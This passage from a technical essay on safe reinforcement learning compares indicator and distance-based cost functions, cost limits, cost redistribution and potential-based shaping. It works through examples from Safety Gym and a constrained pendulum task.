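Some papers describe the cost differently. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023), a paper on designing cost functions automatically, criticises indicator costs in its main text, but its appendix gives the Safety Gym hazard cost as $\max(0, R - d)$, without converting positive values to 1. The difference does not matter at a cost limit of zero, because both versions are positive in the same states. At a limit of 0.5, however, the indicator cost allows one step inside the region every two episodes, while the depth formula allows five steps per episode at a depth of 0.1 m.

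The conversion also applies to the combined cost, which is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe in that step, however many hazards or obstacles are involved. A robot already inside a hazard can therefore hit a vase without adding to the combined cost. Safety Gym also reports a separate cost for each kind of obstacle, so a designer can limit each one separately.

Even with the same cost function, the total cost depends on the hazard's size. The default radius in *engine.py* is 0.3 m, while OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses 0.2 m in one of its interfaces to Safety-Gymnasium. At the same speed, an agent crossing through the centre incurs the cost on 30 steps with the larger radius and 20 with the smaller.

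### Learning from a cost that is mostly zero

An agent that has never entered the region has only received costs of zero, so its cost critic learns to predict zero everywhere, including one step from the edge. How long this lasts depends on the task. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page describes eight hazards, each with a radius of 0.2 m, in a square with 3 m sides. They cover about 11% of the floor, so a robot that wandered evenly over the square would accumulate a cost of about 110 in a 1,000-step episode (calculated from the dimensions). This gives the agent plenty of examples early in training. A single small hazard in a large room would give it far fewer.

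The critic also has difficulty representing the jump in cost at the boundary, because neural networks usually smooth such jumps. In the table above, a path 1 cm outside the patch has zero cost, and a path 1 cm inside has a cost of 7.7 steps. If a critic averaged the true costs over 2 cm on each side of a path, it would return about 1.3 for the outside path and 6.6 for the inside one (calculated from the formula). The overestimate outside the patch acts as a small accidental margin, but the underestimate inside makes a slight incursion look less serious than it is.

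Examples of violations become scarce again once the agent is mostly safe, and the pressure to remove the remaining violations weakens as they become rarer. Suppose one episode in 50 contains a violation lasting 5 steps, and the algorithm updates the policy after every 20 episodes. About two thirds of the batches will contain no violation, and so no data that could correct the critic's estimate of the cost of violations. The average cost per episode is 0.1, so with a limit of zero and a step size of 0.01, the Lagrange multiplier rises by an average of only 0.001 per update and takes about 1,000 updates to rise by 1.

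### Cost limits of zero and below

He et al. tested whether a strict enough cost limit could remove the remaining violations by training CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym. The average cost fell to 0.5 with a limit of 0.5, but violations remained with a limit of zero, even after training converged for both algorithms.

They observed that the cost oscillates around the limit instead of staying below it. This is a particular problem at a limit of zero, because the total cost cannot be negative, so any oscillation is upward and keeps the average above zero. A zero limit is also much more demanding than a small positive one, because the average is zero only if every episode is free of violations.

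The researchers then set limits below zero, which no policy can meet, to make the algorithms more cautious. CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of $-0.1$ and reached zero at $-1.0$, but its reward fell sharply. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at a limit of zero.

He and colleagues attribute the difference to how each algorithm uses the limit. With a negative limit, almost every CPO update only reduces cost, so the algorithm stops optimizing reward. CPO relies on a predicted cost, which can fall slightly below zero because of estimation error. That may be why a limit of $-0.1$ left a few violations.

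In PPO-Lagrangian's objective, $J_r - \lambda(J_c - d)$, the term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy, so for a given multiplier, changing $d$ does not change the update's direction. This explanation holds for a single update but is incomplete for a whole training run, because $d$ also affects how the multiplier changes. Under the simple update rule, a limit of $-1.0$ and a step size of 0.01 would raise the multiplier by at least 0.01 at each update, and the penalty should eventually dominate. The training run may have been too short for that, or the implementation may have restrained the multiplier.

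The experiment shows that lowering the limit does not reliably eliminate violations, at least for these two algorithms. He and colleagues concluded that the cost function itself had to change. They first tried costs based on the change in distance to a hazard, then searched automatically for an additional cost. The search brought both algorithms to zero violations on the Point robot's tasks, with some loss of reward.

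A safeguard such as Zhao and colleagues' checks each action before the agent takes it, so it can come close to zero violations without relying on the limit. Like Kwon and colleagues' filter, it needs a model that predicts the robot's motion, whereas CPO and PPO-Lagrangian need none.

### Spreading a single cost over the episode

Some datasets contain even fewer costs than an ordinary indicator provides. If a human supervisor or an automatic monitor stops the robot at its first unsafe step, the episode has a single cost of 1 at the end. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) spread that cost over the earlier steps. They study *offline* learning, in which the algorithm trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot run new trials.

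Their method trains a sequence model, a neural network that predicts the episode's total cost at each step from what has happened so far. The new cost of each step is the change in that prediction. Suppose the predictions over a four-step episode are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and the episode ends in a violation. The first three steps cost 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The last one costs 0.1 plus a correction of 0.1, which brings the total to 1. The third step has the highest cost because it did most to make the violation predictable. The costs in a safe episode add up to zero, but some steps may have negative costs because the prediction can rise during a near miss and fall afterwards.

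The paper's equivalence result follows from this correction. If $\tilde c_t$ is the new cost of step $t$ and $C(\tau)$ is the original total for episode $\tau$, then $\sum_t \tilde c_t = C(\tau)$ for every episode. Each policy therefore keeps the same expected total cost, so the same policies meet the limit and the best of them is unchanged. The Lagrangian objective is also unchanged for every value of the multiplier. All of this holds even when the model predicts poorly, because the correction cancels any error in the total, and poor predictions only put costs on the wrong steps.

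The proof adds up costs without discounting, although the paper defines its decision problem with a discount factor below 1. Discounting breaks the equivalence because earlier costs count for more. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at the hundredth step has a discounted value of 0.37, while the same cost spread evenly over the hundred steps has a value of 0.63 (calculated from the definition). A policy that always produced this episode would meet a discounted limit of 0.5 with the single cost but exceed it with the spread cost.

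Stopping each episode at the first unsafe step also limits the total cost to 0 or 1, so its average over episodes is the probability that an episode contains a violation. The total no longer reflects how long the agent stays inside the region.

Because of this equivalence, redistribution cannot make the ideal solution safer. Its benefit has to come from easier learning, since the critic gets information at every step instead of only at the end. Gelo and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway, where coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle was unsafe, and on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to keep its tip out of a spherical hazard. For each task, they recorded 5,000 episodes from policies trained to earn reward without regard to safety. They compared their method with training on only the final cost, with a classifier that estimated how dangerous each step was, and with training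 that ignored cost.

They report that redistribution reduced violation rates roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the highway, the critic trained on the single final cost returned values near zero even when the car was dangerously close to others. With redistributed costs, the critic's values rose gradually as the car approached traffic. The method also lowered violations on data from purely random driving, and it was less sensitive than the alternatives to moving the stop labels by up to 15 steps or reversing 20% of the safety labels.

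The evidence on reward is weaker. Reward on the highway was not significantly lower than with the policy that ignored cost ($p = 0.3483$), but the published averages cover only five training runs, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss. The researchers also tried several cost limits and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations, so a designer who has to choose a limit in advance may get a smaller improvement.

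Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the sequence model finds statistical associations, not causes. If the recorded cars usually changed lanes just before a collision, for example, the model could assign a cost to changing lanes even when that was the right response. The method also handles only one yes-or-no constraint so far. *TraCeS* (Low and Kumar, 2025) addresses a similar problem, but according to Gelo and colleagues its method requires new safety labels during training, which is impossible with a fixed set of recordings.

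### The case for indicators

Despite these difficulties, indicator costs are often the easiest to specify and report. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends using only indicator costs because they make it easier to specify the desired behaviour. The designer has to decide which states count as unsafe and how many steps in them are acceptable, but not how much worse one unsafe state is than another.

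The total also makes training runs of different lengths easier to compare. Ray and colleagues divide all the cost incurred during training by the number of steps taken, which for an indicator cost gives the fraction of steps that were unsafe. They acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same average as a steady one.

An indicator total does not depend on units either. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies a depth-based cost by 100 but leaves the number of steps inside unchanged. Software written for indicator costs can give wrong results with other costs. MASA's monitor, for example, counts a step as unsafe when its cost is at least 0.5. With Safety-Gymnasium's depth formula, a hazard of radius 0.3 m and $k = 1$, the cost would never exceed 0.3, so the monitor would record no unsafe steps even if the robot stayed at the centre of the hazard.

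## Charging by distance: the common formulas and what their totals measure

An indicator cost is the same at the edge of a hazard as at its centre. A distance-based cost can rise towards the centre, or begin to rise before the robot enters the hazard. But its total, unlike that of an indicator cost, is not the number of steps spent in the hazard, so the same cost limit means something different under each formula.

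The table compares the common cost formulas for a circular unsafe patch of radius $R = 0.2$ m. In this section, $d$ is the distance from the robot to the patch's centre and $L$ is the cost limit. The slope is the change in cost for each extra metre from the centre. The other constants are invented: $W = 0.4$ m, $\alpha = 0.2$ m, $\beta = 0.1$ m and $\kappa = 0.1$ m.

| Form | Cost per step | Slope | $d=0$ | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
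|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 if $d \le R$, else 0 | 0, with a jump at $R$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Depth | $\max(0, R-d)$ | −1 inside, 0 outside | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cone | $\max(0, 1-d/W)$ | −2.5 up to $W$, then 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hinge | $\min(1, \max(0, 1-(d-R)/\alpha))$ | 0 inside, −5 for the next 0.2 m, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-d/\beta}$ | $-e^{-d/\beta}/\beta$ | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
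| Inverse distance | $\kappa/d$ | $-\kappa/d^2$ | unbounded | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Change in distance | $d_{t-1}-d_t$ | depends on movement | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last row assumes that the robot is heading straight for the centre at 0.02 m per step.

The depth total is the number of steps inside the patch multiplied by the average depth. The cone is the depth formula for a larger circle of radius $W$, divided by $W$, so its total combines time near the centre with closeness to it. The hinge total is the number of violations plus a partial cost for each near miss. Exponential and inverse costs are positive everywhere, so their totals measure closeness over the whole episode. A cost based on the change in distance measures the robot's approach to the hazard, and its total is little guide to where the robot has been.

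### Depth against duration

A robot that drives through the centre of the patch at 0.02 m per step spends 20 steps inside at an average depth of 0.1 m, for a total depth cost of about 2.0. A robot that stays 0.01 m inside the edge for 200 steps also has a total of 2.0. (All figures for this patch are calculated from the formulas, not measured.)

| Path | Indicator total | Depth total | Greatest depth |
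|---|---|---|---|
| Through the centre, 20 steps | 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 m |
| 0.01 m inside the edge, 200 steps | 200 | 2.0 | 0.01 m |

By the indicator, the second path is ten times worse; by the greatest depth, the first is twenty times worse; and by the depth total, the two are equal. Any of these rankings could be right, depending on the harm. Time may matter most for heat, and the greatest depth for a pond that floods the electronics at a certain level. The depth total suits a harm that grows in proportion to both depth and time.

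The depth cost gives a robot in the middle of the patch a stronger reason to change course than the indicator cost does. If the robot's path moves from the centre to 0.1 m away, the depth total falls by 46%, from 2.0 to 1.07, while the indicator total falls by only 13%. Near the edge, the depth cost gives a weaker reason, so it does little to discourage the last, shallow violations, which is a serious weakness if any contact with the patch is unacceptable. A path 0.19 m from the centre has an indicator total of 6.2 steps but a depth total of only 0.04, about one fiftieth of the depth total for a central crossing.

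One remedy is to use $1 + (R-d)/R$ inside the patch and 0 outside, so that every step inside costs at least 1 and deeper steps cost more. The central crossing then costs about 30 and the path along the edge 210. Alternatively, the designer can define two costs, one counting steps inside the patch and one measuring depth, and give each its own limit. This avoids having to decide how many shallow steps are as bad as one deep one.

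### Carrying a limit from one cost to another

A limit of 25 under the indicator cost permits the central crossing but forbids the path along the edge. The same limit under the depth cost permits both, because each totals 2.0. A robot that stayed at the centre would need 125 steps to reach 25.

No single factor converts the old totals to the new ones. The total for the central crossing falls from 20 to 2.0, a factor of 0.1, and the total for the path along the edge falls from 200 to 2.0, a factor of 0.01. The designer therefore has to choose the new limit by calculating totals for paths that are barely acceptable and paths that are not.

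Changing the units of a cost multiplies every cost by a constant $k$, and multiplying the limit by $k$ as well leaves exactly the same policies within it. A Lagrangian method also needs a new step size. The multiplier must become $\lambda/k$ to keep the penalty the same, so each update should be $1/k$ of its old size. But each update is now the step size times $k(J_c - L)$, where $J_c$ is the old expected cost and $L$ is the old limit, so the step size must be divided by $k^2$. For example, changing a depth cost from metres to centimetres means multiplying the limit by 100 and dividing the step size by 10,000. In CPO, both sides of the cost condition scale together, so the solution stays the same, although a neural-network critic may still train differently on larger numbers.

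Benchmarks do not always adjust for scale. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the scale of costs in Safety-Gymnasium depends on the task. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of eight simulated tasks. The cost of some hazards grows with penetration, and the cost of a height rule grows as the robot rises above a threshold. Speed limits, forbidden ground contacts and boundaries have costs of 0 or 1. In each task, *CRAX* counts a policy as safe if its average total cost is below 25. For a speed limit, that means an average of fewer than 25 steps of speeding. For the height rule, the limit applies to a sum of excess heights, so its strictness depends on the scale factor. A score that counts the tasks in which an algorithm was "safe" therefore combines different standards. Tomilin and colleagues also test other limits, which shows how much a result depends on the limit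 chosen.

### Whether a gradual cost is easier to learn

Zhang and colleagues define their cost as 1 or 0 in the main text, but their appendix says that they trained the risk estimate with a hinge. The cost is

$$\hat c = \max\!\big(0,\ 1 - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{dist}(s, S_{\text{unsafe}})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{dist}$ is the distance to the unsafe set and is zero inside it. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for a point robot that must stay between boundaries and to 0.05 for a simulated runner that must keep one part of its body within a range of heights. With $\alpha = 0$, they use the ordinary indicator.

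Zhang and colleagues prefer the hinge because it is continuous, so errors in the learned estimate should have less effect than with an indicator cost, which jumps from 0 to 1. The geometry supports this. If an estimator blurs the cost over 0.02 m on either side of each point, its largest error is 0.5 for the indicator and 0.025 for the hinge in the table. However, they did not run their method with both costs, so they did not measure how much the hinge helped.

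Their hinge is also never lower than the indicator, so an average hinge total of at most 25 guarantees an average of at most 25 violations. The depth cost offers no such guarantee. But the hinge can rule out harmless paths, because a robot that passes 0.1 m clear of the patch has a total of 8.6 without committing a violation.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) gives partial evidence on gradual costs. It trains models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. A separate vision-language model rates each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room remains to manoeuvre. A weighted sum of these ratings, calibrated against a single safe-or-unsafe label for each episode, gives a graded measure of safety. Compared with a binary collision signal, with the rest of the method unchanged, the graded measure gave higher task success on three of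 four tasks but a higher total cost on two.

This result may not carry over to an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, because Tayal and Nambi's critic estimates the worst future moment, discounted for delay, instead of the sum of future costs. That estimate is closer to the "greatest depth" column above than to either total. The graded measure also contains information about heading and room to manoeuvre that the collision signal lacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cost's shape.

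*NFQ2.0* (2025) isolates the shape better, but for a task cost rather than a safety cost. A controller learned to balance a pole on a cart, with or without a cost term for the distance to the target angle. Over five training runs, learning was much slower on average without the term. According to the paper, the average costs of the two versions cannot be compared directly because the cost functions differ. The same applies to safety costs, so any comparison of shapes should count violations separately.

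### Charging for the approach

He et al. ran the most direct comparison of hand-written cost functions. They trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym with three costs based on $d_{t-1} - d_t$, the reduction in distance to the nearest hazard during one step, and measured violations with the original cost. The table gives their descriptions of the training curves.

| Cost per step | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
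|---|---|---|
| $\max(d_{t-1}-d_t,\ 0)$ | Quickly reached zero violations, but reward suffered | Ended near zero violations with satisfactory reward |
| $d_{t-1}-d_t$ | Violations remained | Violations remained |
| 1 if $d_{t-1}-d_t \ge 0$, else 0 | Zero violations, very large loss of reward | Near zero violations, very large loss of reward |

For the second cost, they discuss only the violations. They attribute its failure to negative values, which make a limit of zero meaningless in most situations. Adding up the steps shows exactly what goes wrong. Each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so over an episode of $T$ steps

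$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_{t-1}-d_t) = d_0 - d_T .$$

The total depends only on the starting and final distances. A robot that starts 1.2 m from the centre of the only hazard, drives straight through it and stops 1.2 m beyond has a total of zero. If it drives 0.3 m further, its total is −0.3, which is better than the zero it would get by never moving. A limit of zero on the total requires only that the robot finish, on average, at least as far from a hazard as it started.

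Discounting changes this only slightly. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the total becomes the starting distance minus an average of all later distances, weighted toward the earlier ones. This gives the robot a reason to stay far away on average, but a brief crossing barely changes that average.

In the clipped version, in the first row, moving away from a hazard no longer reduces the total. The total is the distance the robot has travelled towards hazards, so an approach from 3 m to 2 m costs as much as one from 1 m to the centre. A robot that starts 1.12 m from the centre and passes 0.5 m to one side, leaving 0.3 m of clear floor between it and the patch, has a total of 0.62. Driving into the centre from the same distance costs 1.12, so the safe path has more than half the cost of the unsafe one. A robot that stays still inside the patch adds nothing to its total.

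A limit of zero on the clipped cost forbids every step towards the nearest hazard. A robot that has to reach goals in a cluttered room can rarely meet that limit, so CPO probably lost reward here for the same reason as with negative limits. PPO-Lagrangian keeps some weight on reward as long as its multiplier is finite.

The third cost is even harsher. He and colleagues describe it as assigning 1 to any step that brings the robot closer, but the formula uses $\ge$, so it also assigns 1 to standing still. A robot that never moves accumulates 1,000 in a 1,000-step episode. Only a robot that retreats at every step avoids the cost, which is consistent with the very large loss of reward. Replacing $\ge$ with $>$ would remove the cost of standing still, but the cost would still not depend on the size of the step, so a fast approach would accumulate less than a slow one, just as a fast crossing does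 under an indicator cost.

A cost for approaching a hazard makes more sense if it applies only near the hazard. For example, at a given approach speed, the safety index used by Zhao and colleagues is positive only within a certain distance of the obstacle.

The cost that He and colleagues found by automatic search is also local, applying to positions next to the hazard. They started with 50 random candidates, each a tiny neural network with 41 parameters that converted hazard-sensor readings into a non-negative cost. They trained both algorithms with each candidate added to the original cost, kept the best tenth of the candidates, and randomly altered those to produce the next generation. With the winning candidate added, violations reached zero, although neither algorithm brought the combined cost down to the limit of zero. With the new cost alone, some violations remained, but far fewer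 than with the original cost alone.

### Additions that leave the constraint unchanged

The cancellation that ruins the unclipped cost is useful when the designer adds the same kind of term to a cost that already works. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which additions to a reward leave the best policies unchanged. Their answer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called a *potential*, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$. They also show how to build potentials from distances.

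The same addition works for a cost. With $c' = c + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the intermediate potentials cancel, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows for rewards, and the discounted total over $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) .$$

The policy cannot influence the starting state $s_0$. The term for the final state shrinks to zero as episodes get longer, provided $\gamma < 1$ and the potential is bounded. Every policy's expected cost then falls by the average starting potential, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$. If the designer lowers the limit by the same amount, to $L - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$, the same policies meet it.

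Suppose the robot is always within 2 m of the patch's centre, and let $\Phi = 2 - d$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. If every episode starts 1.5 m from the centre, the starting potential is 0.5, so a discounted limit of 5 becomes 4.5. At a distance of 1 m, a step of 0.02 m towards the patch adds about 0.01 to the cost, a step of 0.02 m away subtracts about 0.03, and standing still subtracts 0.01. The critic now receives information about distance at every step, and driving back and forth cannot build up a credit.

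*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that an addition that shifts the discounted total of every possible episode by the same constant must come from a potential, apart from changes to transitions that can never occur. Adding a hinge or an exponential to an indicator therefore changes what the limit permits. The designer may want that change, for example to create a margin, but should not treat the added term as merely an aid to learning.

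The result has conditions that are easy to break. In an episode of 100 steps, $\gamma^T$ is still 0.37, so a policy can lower its total by finishing far from the hazard. Setting the potential of the final state to zero removes this effect for episodes of any length. The added term must also use the same $\gamma$ as the total that the limit applies to. Many implementations train the critic on discounted costs but compare the limit with an undiscounted total. In the example above, staying 1 m from the centre for 1,000 steps would lower the undiscounted total by about 10, while staying at the patch's edge would lower it by about 18, so the added term would reward staying close to the hazard.

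The unclipped cost in He et al. is the potential form with $\Phi = -d$ and $\gamma = 1$, but they used it in place of the original cost. This left no original cost for the added terms to supplement and removed the constraint on violations. They conclude that a cost function must be non-negative, which goes further than their experiment supports. Negative terms can be harmless if the original cost remains and the limit is adjusted with the potential.

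Many methods assume non-negative costs. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration, and Tomilin and colleagues both include the assumption in their problem definitions. Some algorithms track how much of the cost limit is left during an episode, and negative costs would let the robot increase that amount. Converting every cost to 0 or 1, as Safety Gym does by default, would prevent negative costs from cancelling positive ones, as would using a critic that can only output positive numbers.

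If all episodes have the same length, the designer can avoid negative values by adding a constant to every step. In the example, the lowest possible addition is about −0.04, so a constant of 0.04 is enough. Over a very long episode, this constant raises the discounted total by $0.04/(1-0.99) = 4$, so the limit rises from 4.5 to 8.5. If the robot can end an episode early, the constant creates an incentive to do so.

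Training the critic on the shaped cost and updating the multiplier from the original cost is usually simpler. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for the optimal policy, shaping changes the value of each action by $-\Phi(s)$, and the same calculation works for any fixed policy. This shift depends only on the current state, so differences between actions are unaffected and the limit does not need to move. Using the original cost also keeps random variation in starting positions from affecting the multiplier. If starting potentials have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over a batch of 20 episodes has a standard deviation of about 0.11, which could hide a violation rate of one step in every ten episodes.

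A potential, like the redistributed costs of Gelo and colleagues, can make the original constraint easier to learn but cannot correct a cost that permits the wrong behaviour.

### Errors that change the shape

Writing $d$ instead of $R - d$ in the depth formula gives the edge of the patch the highest cost and the centre zero cost. The mistake is hard to notice because a straight crossing through the centre still totals 2.0. But for a straight path that passes 0.1 m from the centre, the total rises to 2.4 when it should fall to 1.07. A robot that already drives through the middle would learn to stay there. Testing two paths at different distances from the centre reveals the error.

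With several hazards, code often finds the nearest centre and applies the formula only to that hazard. This can fail when the hazards differ in size. Suppose a hazard of radius 0.2 m touches one of radius 0.6 m, and the robot is on the line between their centres, 0.3 m from the small hazard's centre and 0.5 m from the large one's. The nearest centre belongs to the small hazard, which the robot is not in, so the cost is zero even though the robot is 0.1 m inside the large hazard. Calculating the cost for each hazard and taking the largest value avoids this.

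The largest value still has a kink wherever the nearest hazard changes. Halfway between two equal hazards, the cost rises toward either one, and a critic that smooths the kink will give slightly wrong estimates there. A cost that includes approach speed can jump at that point. If a robot drives from one hazard to the other at 0.5 m/s, it switches at the midpoint from moving away from the nearest hazard to approaching it at the same speed, so the safety index with $k = 1$ rises by 1.

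A common way to remove kinks is to replace the maximum with $\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_i e^{\kappa c_i}$, where $c_i$ is the cost from hazard $i$ and $\kappa$ now sets the sharpness. This gives a positive cost even when every $c_i$ is zero. With eight hazards and $\kappa = 20$, a robot far from all of them has a cost of $\ln 8/20 \approx 0.10$ per step, or about 104 in a 1,000-step episode. Subtracting $\ln 8/20$ from the cost at each step corrects this.

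Adding the costs of several hazards causes a different problem where those costs overlap. For example, if two patches of radius 0.2 m have centres 0.6 m apart, a robot midway between them is 0.1 m clear of both. Under the cone cost from the table, each patch contributes 0.25, so the sum is 0.5, the same as at the edge of a single patch. The robot may learn to avoid a gap it could safely use. Adding is correct if the harms add, as with heat from two sources, but for collisions the maximum is the better choice.

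Inverse-distance costs can give misleading totals both near the hazard and far from it. Near the centre, the total depends on where the time steps fall. With the formula in the table, a crossing whose closest steps are 0.01 m either side of the centre totals about 43. The same path at the same speed totals about 129 if one step lands 0.001 m from the centre. The cost also never reaches zero, so a robot can exceed its limit without going near the hazard. A robot that stays 2 m from the patch for 1,000 steps accumulates 50, twice a limit of 25.

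Measuring the inverse-distance cost from the patch's edge is worse, because $\kappa/(d-R)$ is negative inside the patch. A robot 0.01 m inside the edge would have a cost of −10 per step, so the formula would reward the violation. A designer who wants an inverse cost can measure from the centre and replace $d$ with $\max(d, 0.05)$, which caps the cost at 2 per step. Subtracting the cost at a chosen cutoff distance, and using zero beyond that distance, removes the cost of being far away.

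## Where the hazard region lies relative to the start and the goal

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour from a correct cost formula if the hazard region covers a place where the agent has to be. A widely reused example is a simulated pendulum whose goal lies inside the hazard region.

### The safe pendulum

The pendulum is a rod on a pivot with a small motor. The agent must swing the rod upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift the rod directly, so the agent swings it back and forth to build up speed, and can then bring it up on either side. The state is the rod's angle $\theta$ from upright and its speed of rotation, and the action is the motor's torque $a$, between −2 and 2.

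Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020), in *SAMBA*, added a safety rule to this task, which comes from OpenAI's Gym library. Their unsafe set runs from 20° to 30° on one side of upright. A margin of 45° at each end gives a hazard region from −25° to 75°, and the cost rises in a straight line from the region's edges to its centre. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, write the cost, with $\theta$ in degrees, as

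$$c(\theta) = 1 - \frac{|\theta - 25|}{50} \quad \text{if } -25 \le \theta \le 75, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

They say that the aim is to force the pendulum to swing up from one side. The formula does favour one side. If the rod moves at 10° per step, arriving from the negative side costs about 0.6 in total. Arriving from the positive side takes the rod through the unsafe set and costs about 4.4. (These figures, and the others for the pendulum unless a paper is named, are calculated from the formulas.)

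But the rod also has to stay at the goal, and the cost at $\theta = 0$ is 0.5 per step. Gym's standard episode has 200 steps, so a rod that stood upright throughout would accumulate a cost of 100 without committing any violations, because upright is 20° from the unsafe set. The difference in cost between arriving from the right side and the wrong side is only 3.8, less than the cost of standing at the goal for eight steps.

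### Leaning away from the hazard

The agent can avoid most of this standing cost by holding the rod at a slight angle on the negative side. The reward per step, with $\theta$ in radians, is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,a^2}{\pi^2 + 6.404},$$

which hardly changes near upright. Gym sets gravity to 10 and the rod's mass and length to 1, so holding the rod still at an angle $\theta$ takes a torque of $5\sin\theta$. The torque limit of 2 therefore allows a lean of up to 23.6°.

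| Lean away from the hazard | Torque needed | Cost per step | Cost over 200 steps | Loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.87 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.2% |
| 15° | 1.29 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.4% |
| 20° | 1.71 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.8% |

Leaning by 20° removes 80% of the cost and loses less than 1% of the reward. Under a Lagrangian method with multiplier $\lambda$, the best resting angle is about $521\lambda$ degrees, up to the torque limit, so a multiplier of 0.04 makes a lean of about 20° optimal. In practice the agent may lean slightly less, because it needs spare torque to correct disturbances.

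A larger multiplier can make the goal worse than doing nothing. A rod that hangs straight down earns a reward of 0.39 per step and incurs no cost. At any multiplier above about 1.2, hanging scores higher than standing exactly upright.

A cost limit can also reverse the designer's intended ranking. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses the same pendulum to test a method in which the agent observes how much of its cost limit remains. It sets the limit at 30, and the paper on safe exploration also uses 35. Suppose the rod reaches the top after 50 steps, which leaves 150 steps at or near the goal. The totals below ignore any cost from earlier swings.

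| Behaviour | Total cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive from the negative side and stand upright | 75.6 | 0 |
| Arrive from the negative side and lean 20° away | 15.0 | 0 |
| Arrive from the positive side, cross the top and lean 20° away | 20.0 | About 1 |

Either limit rules out the first behaviour, which the designer asked for, and permits the third, which takes the rod through the unsafe set.

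### What the trained pendulums did

Both papers report total rewards and costs for the single pendulum but not its resting angle, so it is unclear whether trained agents keep the pendulum leaning. Better evidence comes from a related task in *Sauté RL*, where the agent balances two jointed rods on a moving cart. The paper applies the same cost formula to the angle of the first rod, with a limit of 40 and at most 200 steps per episode.

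The agent can only push the cart, and it cannot hold the rods at a steady lean because the cart would have to keep accelerating. In one set of runs, the average reward was 84.0 and the average cost was 38.2. The reward is at most 1 per step, and Gym's version of the task ends when the rods fall. The rods most likely stood almost upright for 80 to 90 steps, at a cost of just under 0.5 per step, and fell before the step limit. If so, this cost shortened the task by more than half.

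The problem would have been harder to notice in the original experiments, because Cowen-Rivers and colleagues limited episodes to 30 steps and ended them early once the pendulum had been stable for five steps. Their paper defines stability as five rewards at or below −0.01, but the inequality is probably reversed, since Gym's original reward is never above zero and is highest when the pendulum is upright. If the test was for rewards of at least −0.01, the pendulum had to be within about 6° of upright.

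Five steps at the goal cost about 2.5, compared with 100 for a full 200-step episode. Arriving from the correct side saves 3.8, which is more than the 2.5, so the cost function does roughly what it was meant to do. A lean of 20° would also be less attractive, because it would not count as stable and the episode would continue. The later papers kept the cost formula but must have used longer episodes, because the cost never exceeds 1 per step and no policy could exceed a limit of 30 in 30 steps.

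Whether the agent benefits from ending the episode early also depends on the sign of the reward. With Gym's original reward, ending early spares the agent further penalties. The rescaled reward above is close to 1 per step near the top, so ending early would lose the agent most of the reward, and it would do better to stay just outside the stable range.

### When a goal inside the hazard region is a fair test

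In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues say that they designed the cost to create a trade-off between swinging the pendulum up and keeping away from 25°. They also deliberately made reward and cost rise together in the double-pendulum task. They therefore treat the standing cost as part of the test.

On the double pendulum, CPO and a Lagrangian method both met the limit on average, but only by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others. An environment where the agent could earn full reward at no cost would be less likely to reveal this, so a conflict between the goal and the cost is reasonable when the purpose is to compare algorithms.

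This cost design is harder to defend as a way of specifying safe behaviour. In the pendulum task, the goal is outside the unsafe set, so the trade-off between reward and cost comes entirely from the margin. An agent that gives up reward to reduce its ongoing cost does not prevent any violations.

In a real task, the hazard region should include the goal only if time spent there causes harm. Suppose a robot has to read a gauge next to a radioactive source. Each step at the gauge adds to its dose, so the goal belongs inside the hazard region, and the cost limit represents the dose that the designer will accept. Now suppose a cleaning robot's charging dock is near a staircase. The danger is falling down the stairs, and a docked robot won't fall. If the hazard region around the stairs covers the dock, the robot incurs a cost for every step of charging and may learn to avoid the dock.

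The designer can detect the second kind of problem before training by calculating the total cost of an ideal episode. If that episode contains no violations but its total cost exceeds the limit, the designer needs to change the region, the cost function or the limit.

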